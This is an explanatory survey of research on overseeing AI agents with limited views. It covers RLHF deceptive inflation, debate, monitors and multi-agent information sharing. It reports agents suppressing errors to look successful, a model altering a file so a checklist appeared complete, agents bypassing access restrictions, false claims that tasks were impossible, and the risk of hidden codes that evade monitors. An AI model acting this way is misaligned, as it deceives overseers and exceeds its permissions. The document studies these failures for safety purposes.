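In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log file. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with an extra instruction that suppresses error messages.

The evaluator gives 1 point for the driver and another 10 for a working CUDA installation. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 5 + r if the error is suppressed, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

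A log that mentions only the driver has two possible explanations. Either the agent stopped, for a total of 1, or CUDA failed and the agent suppressed the error, for a total of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the second explanation probability h, the log looks worth

> (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A log that shows the error is worth −4. Suppressing errors is therefore worth more whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure still rewards it for doing so.

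The table gives the values for r = 1 in two cases. In case A, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and h is 0.5. In case B, it installs successfully 10% of the time and h is 0.9.

| After installing the driver | True value, A | Apparent value, A | True value, B | Apparent value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

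In case A, the agent should attempt the installation and log any errors, but RLHF trains it to suppress them. This is deceptive inflation because the evaluator then overestimates the agent's work by 1.5 on average.

In case B, the agent should stop because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a log that doesn't mention CUDA that a visible failure looks better to them. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation anyway, which is overjustification.

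Making the evaluator more suspicious fixes the failure in case A but not the one in case B. As long as CUDA has some chance of installing, stopping never looks best, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while an attempt with suppressed errors sometimes produces a message that CUDA is working.

The evaluator's beliefs also stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge its average value correctly, even without observing anything. Real evaluators don't know the policy, especially while training is still changing it.

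When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, the agents switched from suppressing errors to logging them at exactly the predicted threshold. This confirms the algebra, but only in an example with seven states. There is also evidence from language models. According to Lang and Forré, a model in a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, which led the evaluator to believe a checklist was complete. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that models misled people with limited time or competence about the quality of the models' answers and programs. That study doesn't separate the two gaps as cleanly as the log-file example does.

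### Differences in value that feedback can't reveal

The natural fix is to give the training algorithm a model of the evaluator's beliefs. For example, if the evaluator assigns probability h to a hidden failure when a log has no CUDA message, the algorithm can use h to interpret the evaluator's choices. This is sometimes enough to recover the true values, but in other cases they can't be recovered from any amount of feedback.

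Successful installations produce the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees such a log considers the two cases equally likely. Each case is truly worth 10, but only their average can be inferred from the evaluator's choices. A reward function that gives −10 to a success with normal logging and 30 to a success with suppressed errors predicts the same choices, and an agent trained on it would suppress its errors.

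In general, let D be the difference between two candidate value functions. Apart from a constant, the two lead to the same feedback exactly when D meets two conditions:

1. For every observation, D averages to zero over the histories that the evaluator thinks could lie behind it.
2. D is itself the total of some assignment of rewards to states.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences the *ambiguity*. If B is the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, the first condition is BD = 0.

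This condition has the same form as the one for the unseen part of a state. Agent i cannot see a change z in the state when P_i z = 0, and the feedback does not reveal a change D in the values when BD = 0, where P_i and B are linear maps. The two conditions are also connected, because histories that differ only in the unseen part produce the same observation, and feedback about that observation reveals only a weighted average of their values.

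The second condition can still make the difference recoverable, which has no counterpart for states. In another example, an agent installs Python and then may install NumPy, a numerical library. NumPy's installer logs only errors by default, so skipping NumPy and installing it successfully produce the same log. But other logs show how much a failed NumPy installation lowers the value and what Python followed by such a failure is worth, and therefore what Python alone is worth. If the evaluator's beliefs are known, the value of a silent success follows from the value of the ambiguous log.

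Lang and colleagues tested whether accounting for the evaluator's beliefs would help in four settings where standard RLHF chose the wrong action. It led to the best action in three of them. In the fourth, case A of the table, the agent still suppressed errors because of the ambiguity. Case B had the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck.

### Modelling beliefs or adding a monitor

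It is unrealistic to expect an evaluator to have probabilities for every possible history of a complex system, or to expect anyone to write them down. Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as "the ball was grasped". Each history has a certain amount of each feature, and its value is a weighted sum of these amounts. The evaluator applies the same weights to the amounts he or she believes are present.

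If the evaluator praises a robot hand because it seems to have grasped a ball when it is only hovering in front of it, the algorithm can credit the praise to grasping instead of hovering. This also works for skill gaps if correctness is treated as a feature, because an evaluator can see a whole proof and still misjudge whether it is correct.

Feedback determines the evaluator's values completely if the true feature amounts of every possible history are linear combinations of the amounts the evaluator believes are present across all observations. The evaluator can still be wrong about some cases. Suppose the robot sometimes scratches the table. If some videos clearly show scratches, the algorithm can learn how much the evaluator minds them and apply this to videos where they are hidden. If the evaluator never believes there are scratches in any video, the feedback contains no information about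 how much the evaluator minds them.

Learning what the evaluator wants doesn't show whether the evaluator got it. Something still has to detect the hidden scratches, but Lang and Forré's theory assumes that the true features of each history are known. They also admit that nobody can model human beliefs exactly. They show that a richer model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can, and suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. This proposal is preliminary and untested.

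Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-specified beliefs don't carry over to agents that work in free-form language. They instead add a second AI, a monitor, which reads the agent's full record and reports any deception it finds. A fixed verifier, usually another language model, checks the report against the record. The monitor gains c points for correctly exposing a deception, gets 0 for correctly reporting none, and loses c points otherwise. The agent earns the reward for how its work looks, minus a penalty proportional to the monitor's score.

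With a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor reports every deception in equilibrium and the agent doesn't deceive. The penalty must exceed what the agent could gain from the evaluator's errors. With a large enough penalty, an imperfect verifier also works if its average score for any report is off by less than c/2. The correct scores for a right report and a wrong one differ by at least c points, so errors this small can't reverse their order.

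Li and colleagues trained three small models with four to eight billion parameters. On a role-playing test, their method was 26.0% better at reducing deception than the strongest alternative. On a search task and a shopping task, it was 15.3% and 39.8% better, respectively, at completing the task without deception. It also helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

Giving a monitor the agent's full record closes the observation gap only for what is in the record. The monitor would find the suppressed CUDA error, because the record includes the command that suppressed it. It wouldn't find an outside copy of the user data that left no trace in the record.

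### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some work spans too many fields for any single overseer to judge fully. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but be sure that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from judgments like this that only rule out an answer.

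Each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and each answer has its own expert. For each question, the organisers pick one expert at random and ask whether that expert's answer is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer and is called an *ordinary label*. A "no" rules out one answer and is called a *complementary label*.

Suppose the system has accuracy A, and consider the questions with a complementary label:

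1. If the system is right, which happens with probability A, the label never rules out its answer.
2. If the system is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong answers. The label is equally likely to rule out any of these, so it hits the system's answer with probability 1/(K − 1).
3. The share of the system's answers that the labels rule out is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1) on average.
4. If q is the share that survives, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

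> A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system with 10% of its answers ruled out is right about 70% of the time. Counting all the remaining answers as correct would give 90%.

The second step assumes that the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Picking experts at random guarantees this. If a hospital instead sends each case to the specialist who seems most relevant, the labels will tend to rule out plausible answers, which are also the mistakes a system is likely to make. Suppose that, with four options and a true accuracy of 70%, the labels rule out half of the system's wrong answers instead of a third. They then rule out 15% of all its answers, and the formula gives an accuracy of only 55%.

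A complementary label also contains less information than an ordinary one, so the organisers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to get an equally precise estimate. This is 3.5 times as many for four options (K) and an accuracy (A) of 80%, but 71 times as many for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers and used those answers to generate the experts' replies. The table gives the average estimate from three runs and the typical standard deviation within a run. Each estimate from a single type of label used 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions. The last column combines ordinary labels with K − 1 times as many complementary ones.

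| Benchmark | Accuracy on the full set | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |

Two further tests were closer to the intended use. For medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the estimated accuracy was 70.4% with ordinary labels and 68.8% with complementary labels. For Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4% and 10.8%, but the complementary-label estimate had a standard deviation of 16 points, too large to be useful. With a larger set of 3,269 reports, the standard deviation fell to 6 points. No real experts took part in any of these tests, so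 the results confirm the statistics but don't show that specialists can reliably recognise what lies outside their field.

The labels can also guide the design of AI systems. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidates in two automated searches for better ways of organising language-model agents. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, they tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better, so the reported improvement is somewhat overstated.

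All the experts can read the whole question, so they have a skill gap rather than an observation gap. But each expert's training sorts questions into "mine" and "not mine", much as a view sorts states into groups. Like some unqualified agents, a cardiologist who says "not mine" can conclusively reject one answer, heart disease, but must say "unknown" about the others. Choosing the expert at random fixes the share of wrong answers that these partial verdicts catch, which makes them useful in bulk.

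For any answer the system gives, the expert on that answer can always tell whether it is right. Organisers who want to grade only one system should therefore send each question to the expert on the system's answer. Random labels are more useful when there are many systems to grade, as in the automated searches, because the same labels work for all of them.

### Debate about a text the judge can't read

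An overseer with a narrow view can also get help from parties who see more. In a *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers have studied observation gaps with questions about the texts in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In the setup that *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes, both debaters read the text, but the judge sees only the debate transcript, so it learns about the text only from what the debaters quote or claim.

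The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant has 50% accuracy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate, which were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate on QuALITY. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when only the debaters could read the text. In the same setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker ones judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested judges who had the same information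 as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

The judge's partial view helps explain the difference between debate and consultancy. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak before sailing, and a consultant quotes a passage in which the mate warns him. If the judge can confirm that the quotation is genuine, it works like a certificate, because the judge doesn't need the rest of the text to know that the passage exists. But the quotation doesn't rule out other passages that change its meaning. The next page might reveal that the mate only dreamed the conversation. If the consultant leaves that page out, the judge sees the same transcript whether or not the page exists. In a debate, an opponent who has read the text can quote the page.

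If the opponent quotes nothing, that is also evidence, but only to the extent that the opponent would have found such a passage and had room to use it. Omission was a problem in the experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

The hidden-text results of 2023 and 2024 come from much weaker models than today's. Newer experiments are mostly about gaps in skill and knowledge. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". No text was hidden from the judges, but the human judges weren't experts, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges chose the right statement before and after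 the debate.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped human judges, unlike consultancy, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Language models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is weak evidence because the p-value for the difference was 1.0 in their own test.

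Other formats have helped language-model judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the informed models work together to resolve their disagreements instead of trying to win. This approach raised the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a condition for when debate can help an ideal judge. If Y is the right answer, X₀ is what the judge already has and M is what the debaters say, the condition is

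> I(Y; M | X₀) > 0

Debate can help an ideal judge only if the debaters' messages contain information about the answer that the judge lacks. Quotations from a text hidden from the judge can easily provide it. If the judge already has everything the debaters have, debate can help only by making up for a real judge's lack of skill, so the debaters must be more skilled than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate without hidden information helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

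A real judge may not reach a better verdict with new information, because the judge may weigh it badly or see a slanted selection. Quotation rules help with some of these problems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, debaters had to mark their evidence and link to its source. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even if every report is accurate and the verdict is correct, the debaters may still control what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

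Debate also can't reveal what none of the debaters knows. If the Coder, the Tester and the Deployer argued about R4 (no outside copy of user data) in front of a release manager, the manager would hear the same debate whether or not a copy existed.

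## How teams of language-model agents handle divided information

Nobody on the web-service team has the evidence to settle R4, but teams of language models often fail even when their members together have all the evidence they need. The members could in theory pool that evidence, but each has to choose what to mention without knowing what the others have seen.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists first studied divided information in human groups. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the *hidden profile*, a group decision in which all members share some facts and each member also has private ones. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the right option becomes clear only when the members combine their private facts.

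In one such task, four community leaders have to evacuate a village. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or take a driveway or walking trails to North Hill. All four know that the two towns offer good shelter, that the school at North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide blocks the trails there. Each also has one private fact:

- Leader 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
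- Leader 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Leader 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Leader 4 knows that a massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill, which looked like the worst choice.

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose each of the four leaders mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, but a private fact comes up with probability 0.3. The probability that all four private facts come up is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

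Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of experiments in which group members shared some facts and held others privately. These groups discussed substantially more shared than private information, and they found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this design into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks for language models, which they first posted in 2025. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies with people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when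 the facts were divided among them and they did not discuss them.

When the facts are divided among the agents, they vote, discuss the problem in turns and vote again. Nobody tells them that their facts differ. For comparison, single agents receive all the facts and vote without discussion. The tests covered 15 models from 2025, made by OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The table also includes results from 96 people, whom Li and colleagues tested in groups of four.

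| Who | Tasks | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Average of 15 models | 65 | 8–22% (range) | 30.1% | 80.7% |

The models were wrong about 70% of the time when the facts were divided among them and 19% of the time when they had all the facts, so dividing the facts caused most of their errors. Models that did well alone didn't always do well in a team. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 75 percentage points less accurate with divided facts than with all of them.

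Li and colleagues changed the discussion procedure in 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| A short exchange of facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message included all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

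The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Their main failure was not mentioning facts or asking for them. In the transcripts, weaker models often agreed on an option before the private facts came up, while Gemini 2.5 Pro remarked on facts that were new to it and asked for more.

In the short exchange, each agent gave one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds, and a reason the leading option might be wrong. Prompts that only asked for openness worked less well. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when the prompt warned that the agents had different information and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. The standard prompt may have caused some of the failure, because it told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, so an agent with eight facts had to leave most of them out.

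Instructing one of four agents to dissent helped some models and hurt others. It raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Larger teams generally did worse. With GPT-4.1, accuracy after discussion was 51% for three agents, 32% for four, 18% for five, 28% for six and 2% for seven. But each team size was tested on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, so differences between the tasks could explain part of the decline.

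HiddenBench is only indirect evidence about verification, because the agents choose an option instead of judging a stated requirement. A team that chooses East Town has in effect wrongly approved the claim "the tunnel is open", but its members had no way to vote "unknown", as a careful checker might have done. The tasks also contain shared facts that favor a wrong option, which ordinary work may not, so a 30% success rate here doesn't mean that teams get 70% of their decisions wrong elsewhere.

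### Steering the discussion

Babu and colleagues' system, also called Consilience, adds a controller that decides who speaks next and what for. After each message, every agent reports how probable it considers each option. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to choose one of four actions:

- challenge the leading answer
- ask for an explanation of a disagreement
- ask for a new fact
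- invite an agent that has said little to share its evidence.

For the first two actions, it picks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. For the other two, it picks the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is the most likely to have facts the others haven't heard.

A simple controller with fixed thresholds performed best on average. Across 12 models on HiddenBench, it scored 83%, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order and 70% when each agent had all the facts but did not discuss them. Ten of the 12 were open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. The smallest model improved only from 19% to 29%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model from 2026, improved from 43% to 100%.

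Babu and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for the controller's choices. In any given round, there is a chosen probability that the proposed action scores no more than a set limit below the best available one. The limit is set from earlier discussions, and if the shortfall exceeds it, the system takes a better action instead. The score is the controller's own measure of how well the discussion is going, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the final answer. The system also has to try every possible action to measure the shortfall.

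This safeguard seems to add little accuracy. Without it, the same controller averaged 82% on the same 12 models. Removing the option to invite quiet agents to contribute caused the largest average drop in accuracy.

In a second test, on generated travel-planning tasks, the best controller scored 67%, compared with 50% for a fixed speaking order. Agents that had all the facts but no discussion scored 37%. A model may therefore use facts poorly even when it has all of them, and a good discussion can draw its attention to facts it would otherwise overlook.

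### Sharing facts or only opinions

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) comes closer to testing verification. In one of its tasks, one agent knows which part a customer ordered and another knows which part was delivered. The team has to decide whether the delivery meets the order, which resembles R3 (the deployed version is the tested version).

Suppose there are two equally likely types of connector, and the ordered and delivered types are independent. Each agent then correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it sees. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but they can determine whether the connectors match if they share the types they saw.

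The actual test also covered capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities with the best possible formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the facts themselves through a fixed forwarding rule was right in all 60. These results were the same for Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and the small Gemma 4 E4B. The two Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so all their errors came from sending probabilities instead of facts.

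Probabilities can sometimes be a good substitute for the underlying facts. In another task, three agents each had a sensor reading from the same machine, and the sensors' errors were independent, so the formula recovered everything the readings implied about the machine's state. Probabilities work poorly for the connectors because each agent's fact has no bearing on the verdict until it is combined with the other's.

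Chu and Shen also distinguish facts that an agent doesn't send from facts that the recipient misuses. In a third task, one agent has a table of repair decisions and the other knows which error code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text), the two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent first sent the code. When the first agent had to send the table without knowing the code, the limit cut off part of the table, and the models answered 74 correctly. Having the second agent write first didn't help the Gemma model, because its agents left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

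A more compact format fit a table of 1,024 entries into a single message of at most 256 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B received this message and answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When given more room to reason, it answered all 25. It had the whole table both times, so the three errors came from a skill gap.

### How often teams fail to check their work

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 *traces* (records of what the agents did) from seven multi-agent systems working on more realistic tasks. They and human experts developed a list of failure types using 150 traces. The experts' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

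| Type of failure | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Ending the task too early | 6.2% |
| **All three, grouped as "task verification"** | **23.5%** |
| Withholding information (a separate group) | Under 1% |

Verification problems account for 23.5% of the failures, not 23.5% of all runs. Missing and incorrect checks alone account for 17.3% of the failures. That figure probably understates the benefit of better checking, because a good final check might also have caught errors attributed to other causes. The systems used models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, so the shares may be different today.

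Withholding was rare in these traces but common in HiddenBench. It is hard to identify unless the person reading the traces knows what each agent had seen. The setting also matters, because agents that share a workspace have less to withhold.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) removed the common workspace. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own files, tools and passwords. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The failures in their examples can be grouped by who had the information or access that the team needed.

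| Who had what the team needed | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| An agent that nobody asked | The lead agent in a legal case reported an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent had it |
| An agent that didn't realise it | An agent said it had no web access because its browser was off, although it could fetch pages with a script |
| An agent that spoke up | A security agent objected to a malicious software package, but the release engineer shipped it anyway |
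| No agent | Some agents got round the restrictions on their access instead of reporting that they couldn't do the task |

The security agent did what a qualified checker should do, but its "not met" verdict could not stop the release. In the browser example, one member of the team could do the check, but the team treated it as impossible. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, other agents accept such false claims that a task is impossible and then stop trying.

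Lead agents had a directory of the other agents but often contacted none of them unless the task named the documents those agents held. They also often submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, more so in larger teams.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Some agents couldn't check because only one agent had web access in some scenarios, but others could have checked and didn't. Checks did happen where the system enforced them, for example with a program that compared two results and reported a failure when they differed.

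*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar lapse in a forecasting pipeline, where later stages gave a confident probability without verifying that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. Shekkizhar and colleagues report many cases rather than one, but they claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. Their results also can't be used to rank the models, because the labelling was partly automated and each company's models ran in different software.

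### Agents that see only their neighbours

In larger systems, an agent may be able to talk to only a few others. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed agents on networks where each could exchange messages only with its neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gave a final answer, and the team succeeded only if all the answers were consistent with one another.

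The table shows how often teams of 4 to 16 agents solved each of the five tasks. The third column shows whether every wrong result would be visible to at least one agent if agents could compare their final answers with their neighbours'.

| Task | Required result | Always visible? | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All agents choose the same value | Yes | 99% | 100% |
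| Leader election | Exactly one agent is the leader | No | 89% | 96% |
| Matching | Neighbours form pairs, and no two unpaired agents are neighbours | Yes | 75% | 55% |
| Vertex cover | Every link has a coordinator at one end or both, and no coordinator is unnecessary | Yes | 73% | 40% |
| Colouring | Neighbours are in different groups | Yes | 62% | 58% |

Leader election is the only one of these tasks in which every agent could miss an error. If two agents at opposite ends of the network both claim to be the leader, each of their neighbours may see only one leader. Yet both models did better at it than at matching, vertex cover or colouring, where some agent could always spot a mistake. The agents couldn't take full advantage of being able to spot mistakes, because they gave their final answers after the last round of messages and couldn't compare them.

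Grötschla and colleagues tested networks of up to 100 agents and found that strong models did well in small networks but worse as the networks grew. Some of this decline comes from the scoring, because one bad answer can make the whole team fail. If each agent independently gets its part right 97% of the time, a team of 4 succeeds 89% of the time, a team of 16 succeeds 61% of the time and a team of 100 succeeds 5% of the time. For a team of 100 to succeed 90% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

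## What coverage implies for overseeing groups of AI agents

A company that runs a group of agents can add overseers, either people or language models, instead of leaving the agents to check each other. The definitions of coverage and pooling give an argument about when more overseers help:

1. Some requirements on a group of agents concern relations among the agents or sequences of their actions.
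2. Each overseer sees only some of the transcripts, tools or time spans.
3. Nobody can certify a requirement unless one overseer's view settles it or several overseers' views settle it jointly.
4. Adding overseers with the same views therefore doesn't extend what the team can certify.

This argument is an inference, because Amornbunchornvej makes no claim about overseeing AI. It depends only on the step that equal views lead to equal verdicts, which applies to any overseer.

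### Requirements on the whole group

Suppose a company has two purchasing agents, North and South, and forbids them from paying any supplier more than a combined $10,000 a day. If each pays the same supplier $6,000 on the same day, neither payment breaks the limit by itself, but the two together do.

Other requirements concern the order of one agent's actions. An agent might read a customer file on Monday and send an attachment to an outside address on Wednesday. Either action may be harmless by itself, and whether the agent leaked the customer's data depends on whether the attachment contained any of it.

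OpenAI changed its monitoring for this reason, as described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations hadn't caught, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, or trajectories, explaining that watching single actions no longer shows where a run lasting hours or days is heading.

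In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that were meant to be isolated but communicated with each other. Isolation depends on what passes between agents, so one agent's record may not be enough to check it. If an agent leaves a note in a shared place, for example, its own record may show the note but not whether another agent read it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, which describes research the foundation wants to fund, counts collusion, cascading failures and new collective capabilities as risks of whole populations of agents. It warns that oversight designed for single agents may not scale to these populations.

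One objection is that people seldom write down requirements on AI behaviour exactly. Nobody has specified exactly which behaviours satisfy "the agents must not mislead customers", so there is no set O_k to test.

To show that an overseer can't check a requirement, we don't need an exact line between meeting and violating it. Suppose an overseer reads an agent's messages but can't see the price list. The message "This costs $40" is clearly honest if the listed price is $40 and clearly misleading if it is $25. The overseer sees the same message in both cases, so it is unqualified to check honesty under any definition that gets both cases right. Showing that an overseer is qualified is harder because it also requires deciding every borderline case.

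### Overseers with the same view

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest published guidance on groups of agents. Reid and colleagues observe that when several agents share a task, the evidence of what happened is spread across their contexts, and often no single record contains all of it. If the agents belong to different companies, each company's logs and monitoring normally cover only its own systems.

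The example of the purchasing agents shows the drawback of such a division. Suppose each agent pays the supplier between $0 and $10,000, in whole thousands. Of the 121 possible combinations of payments, 66 respect the limit and 55 break it. One monitor reads North's transcript and another reads South's.

North's monitor can confirm that the pair respected the limit only if North paid nothing. It can never report a violation, because South may have paid nothing. At least one of the two monitors can confirm that the pair respected the limit in 21 combinations of payments, but neither can detect any of the 55 violations.

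Adding ten more monitors that read only North's transcript would not change any of these numbers, but one monitor that reads both transcripts can decide all 121 cases.

In general, adding an overseer doesn't help if an existing one already sees everything the new one would see. As with memory, seeing more never makes an overseer less qualified, so the existing overseer can already check everything the new one could. The new overseer doesn't help when the team pools its views either, because the combined view stays the same.

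| What the new overseer sees | Can a single overseer certify more? | Can the team certify more by pooling? |
|---|---|---|
| Only what one existing overseer already sees | No | No |
| A combination of what several existing overseers see | Possibly | No |
| Something that no existing overseer sees | Possibly | Possibly |

Extra overseers can still help if the existing ones are careless, unskilled or short of time, although overseers that read the same record often make the same mistakes. Ten people who each read a different tenth of a long log have different views, so they don't count as copies in this argument.

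### Widening the view

A company can also give its existing overseers better logs. This agrees with the argument, since coverage can grow when a view widens.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an exported mailing list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist.

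An agent that checks only whether the file exists gets the same result for a real list and an invented one. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have made the two look different. They also recommend mixing models from different companies, but note that the AI Village already had such a mix and the error spread anyway.

More logging can replace an observation gap with a skill gap, because reviewers may not have time to read everything that 50 agents did. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend search and summary tools and a limit on each reviewer's workload. If the workload exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

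Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, could add evidence that isn't in any transcript. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is easier to read, but it doesn't always match what the model then does. Reid and colleagues still consider this reasoning among the best evidence available. They warn that monitoring it may push agents towards hidden codes, and advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training. Paraphrasing messages between agents blocks many but not all hidden signals.

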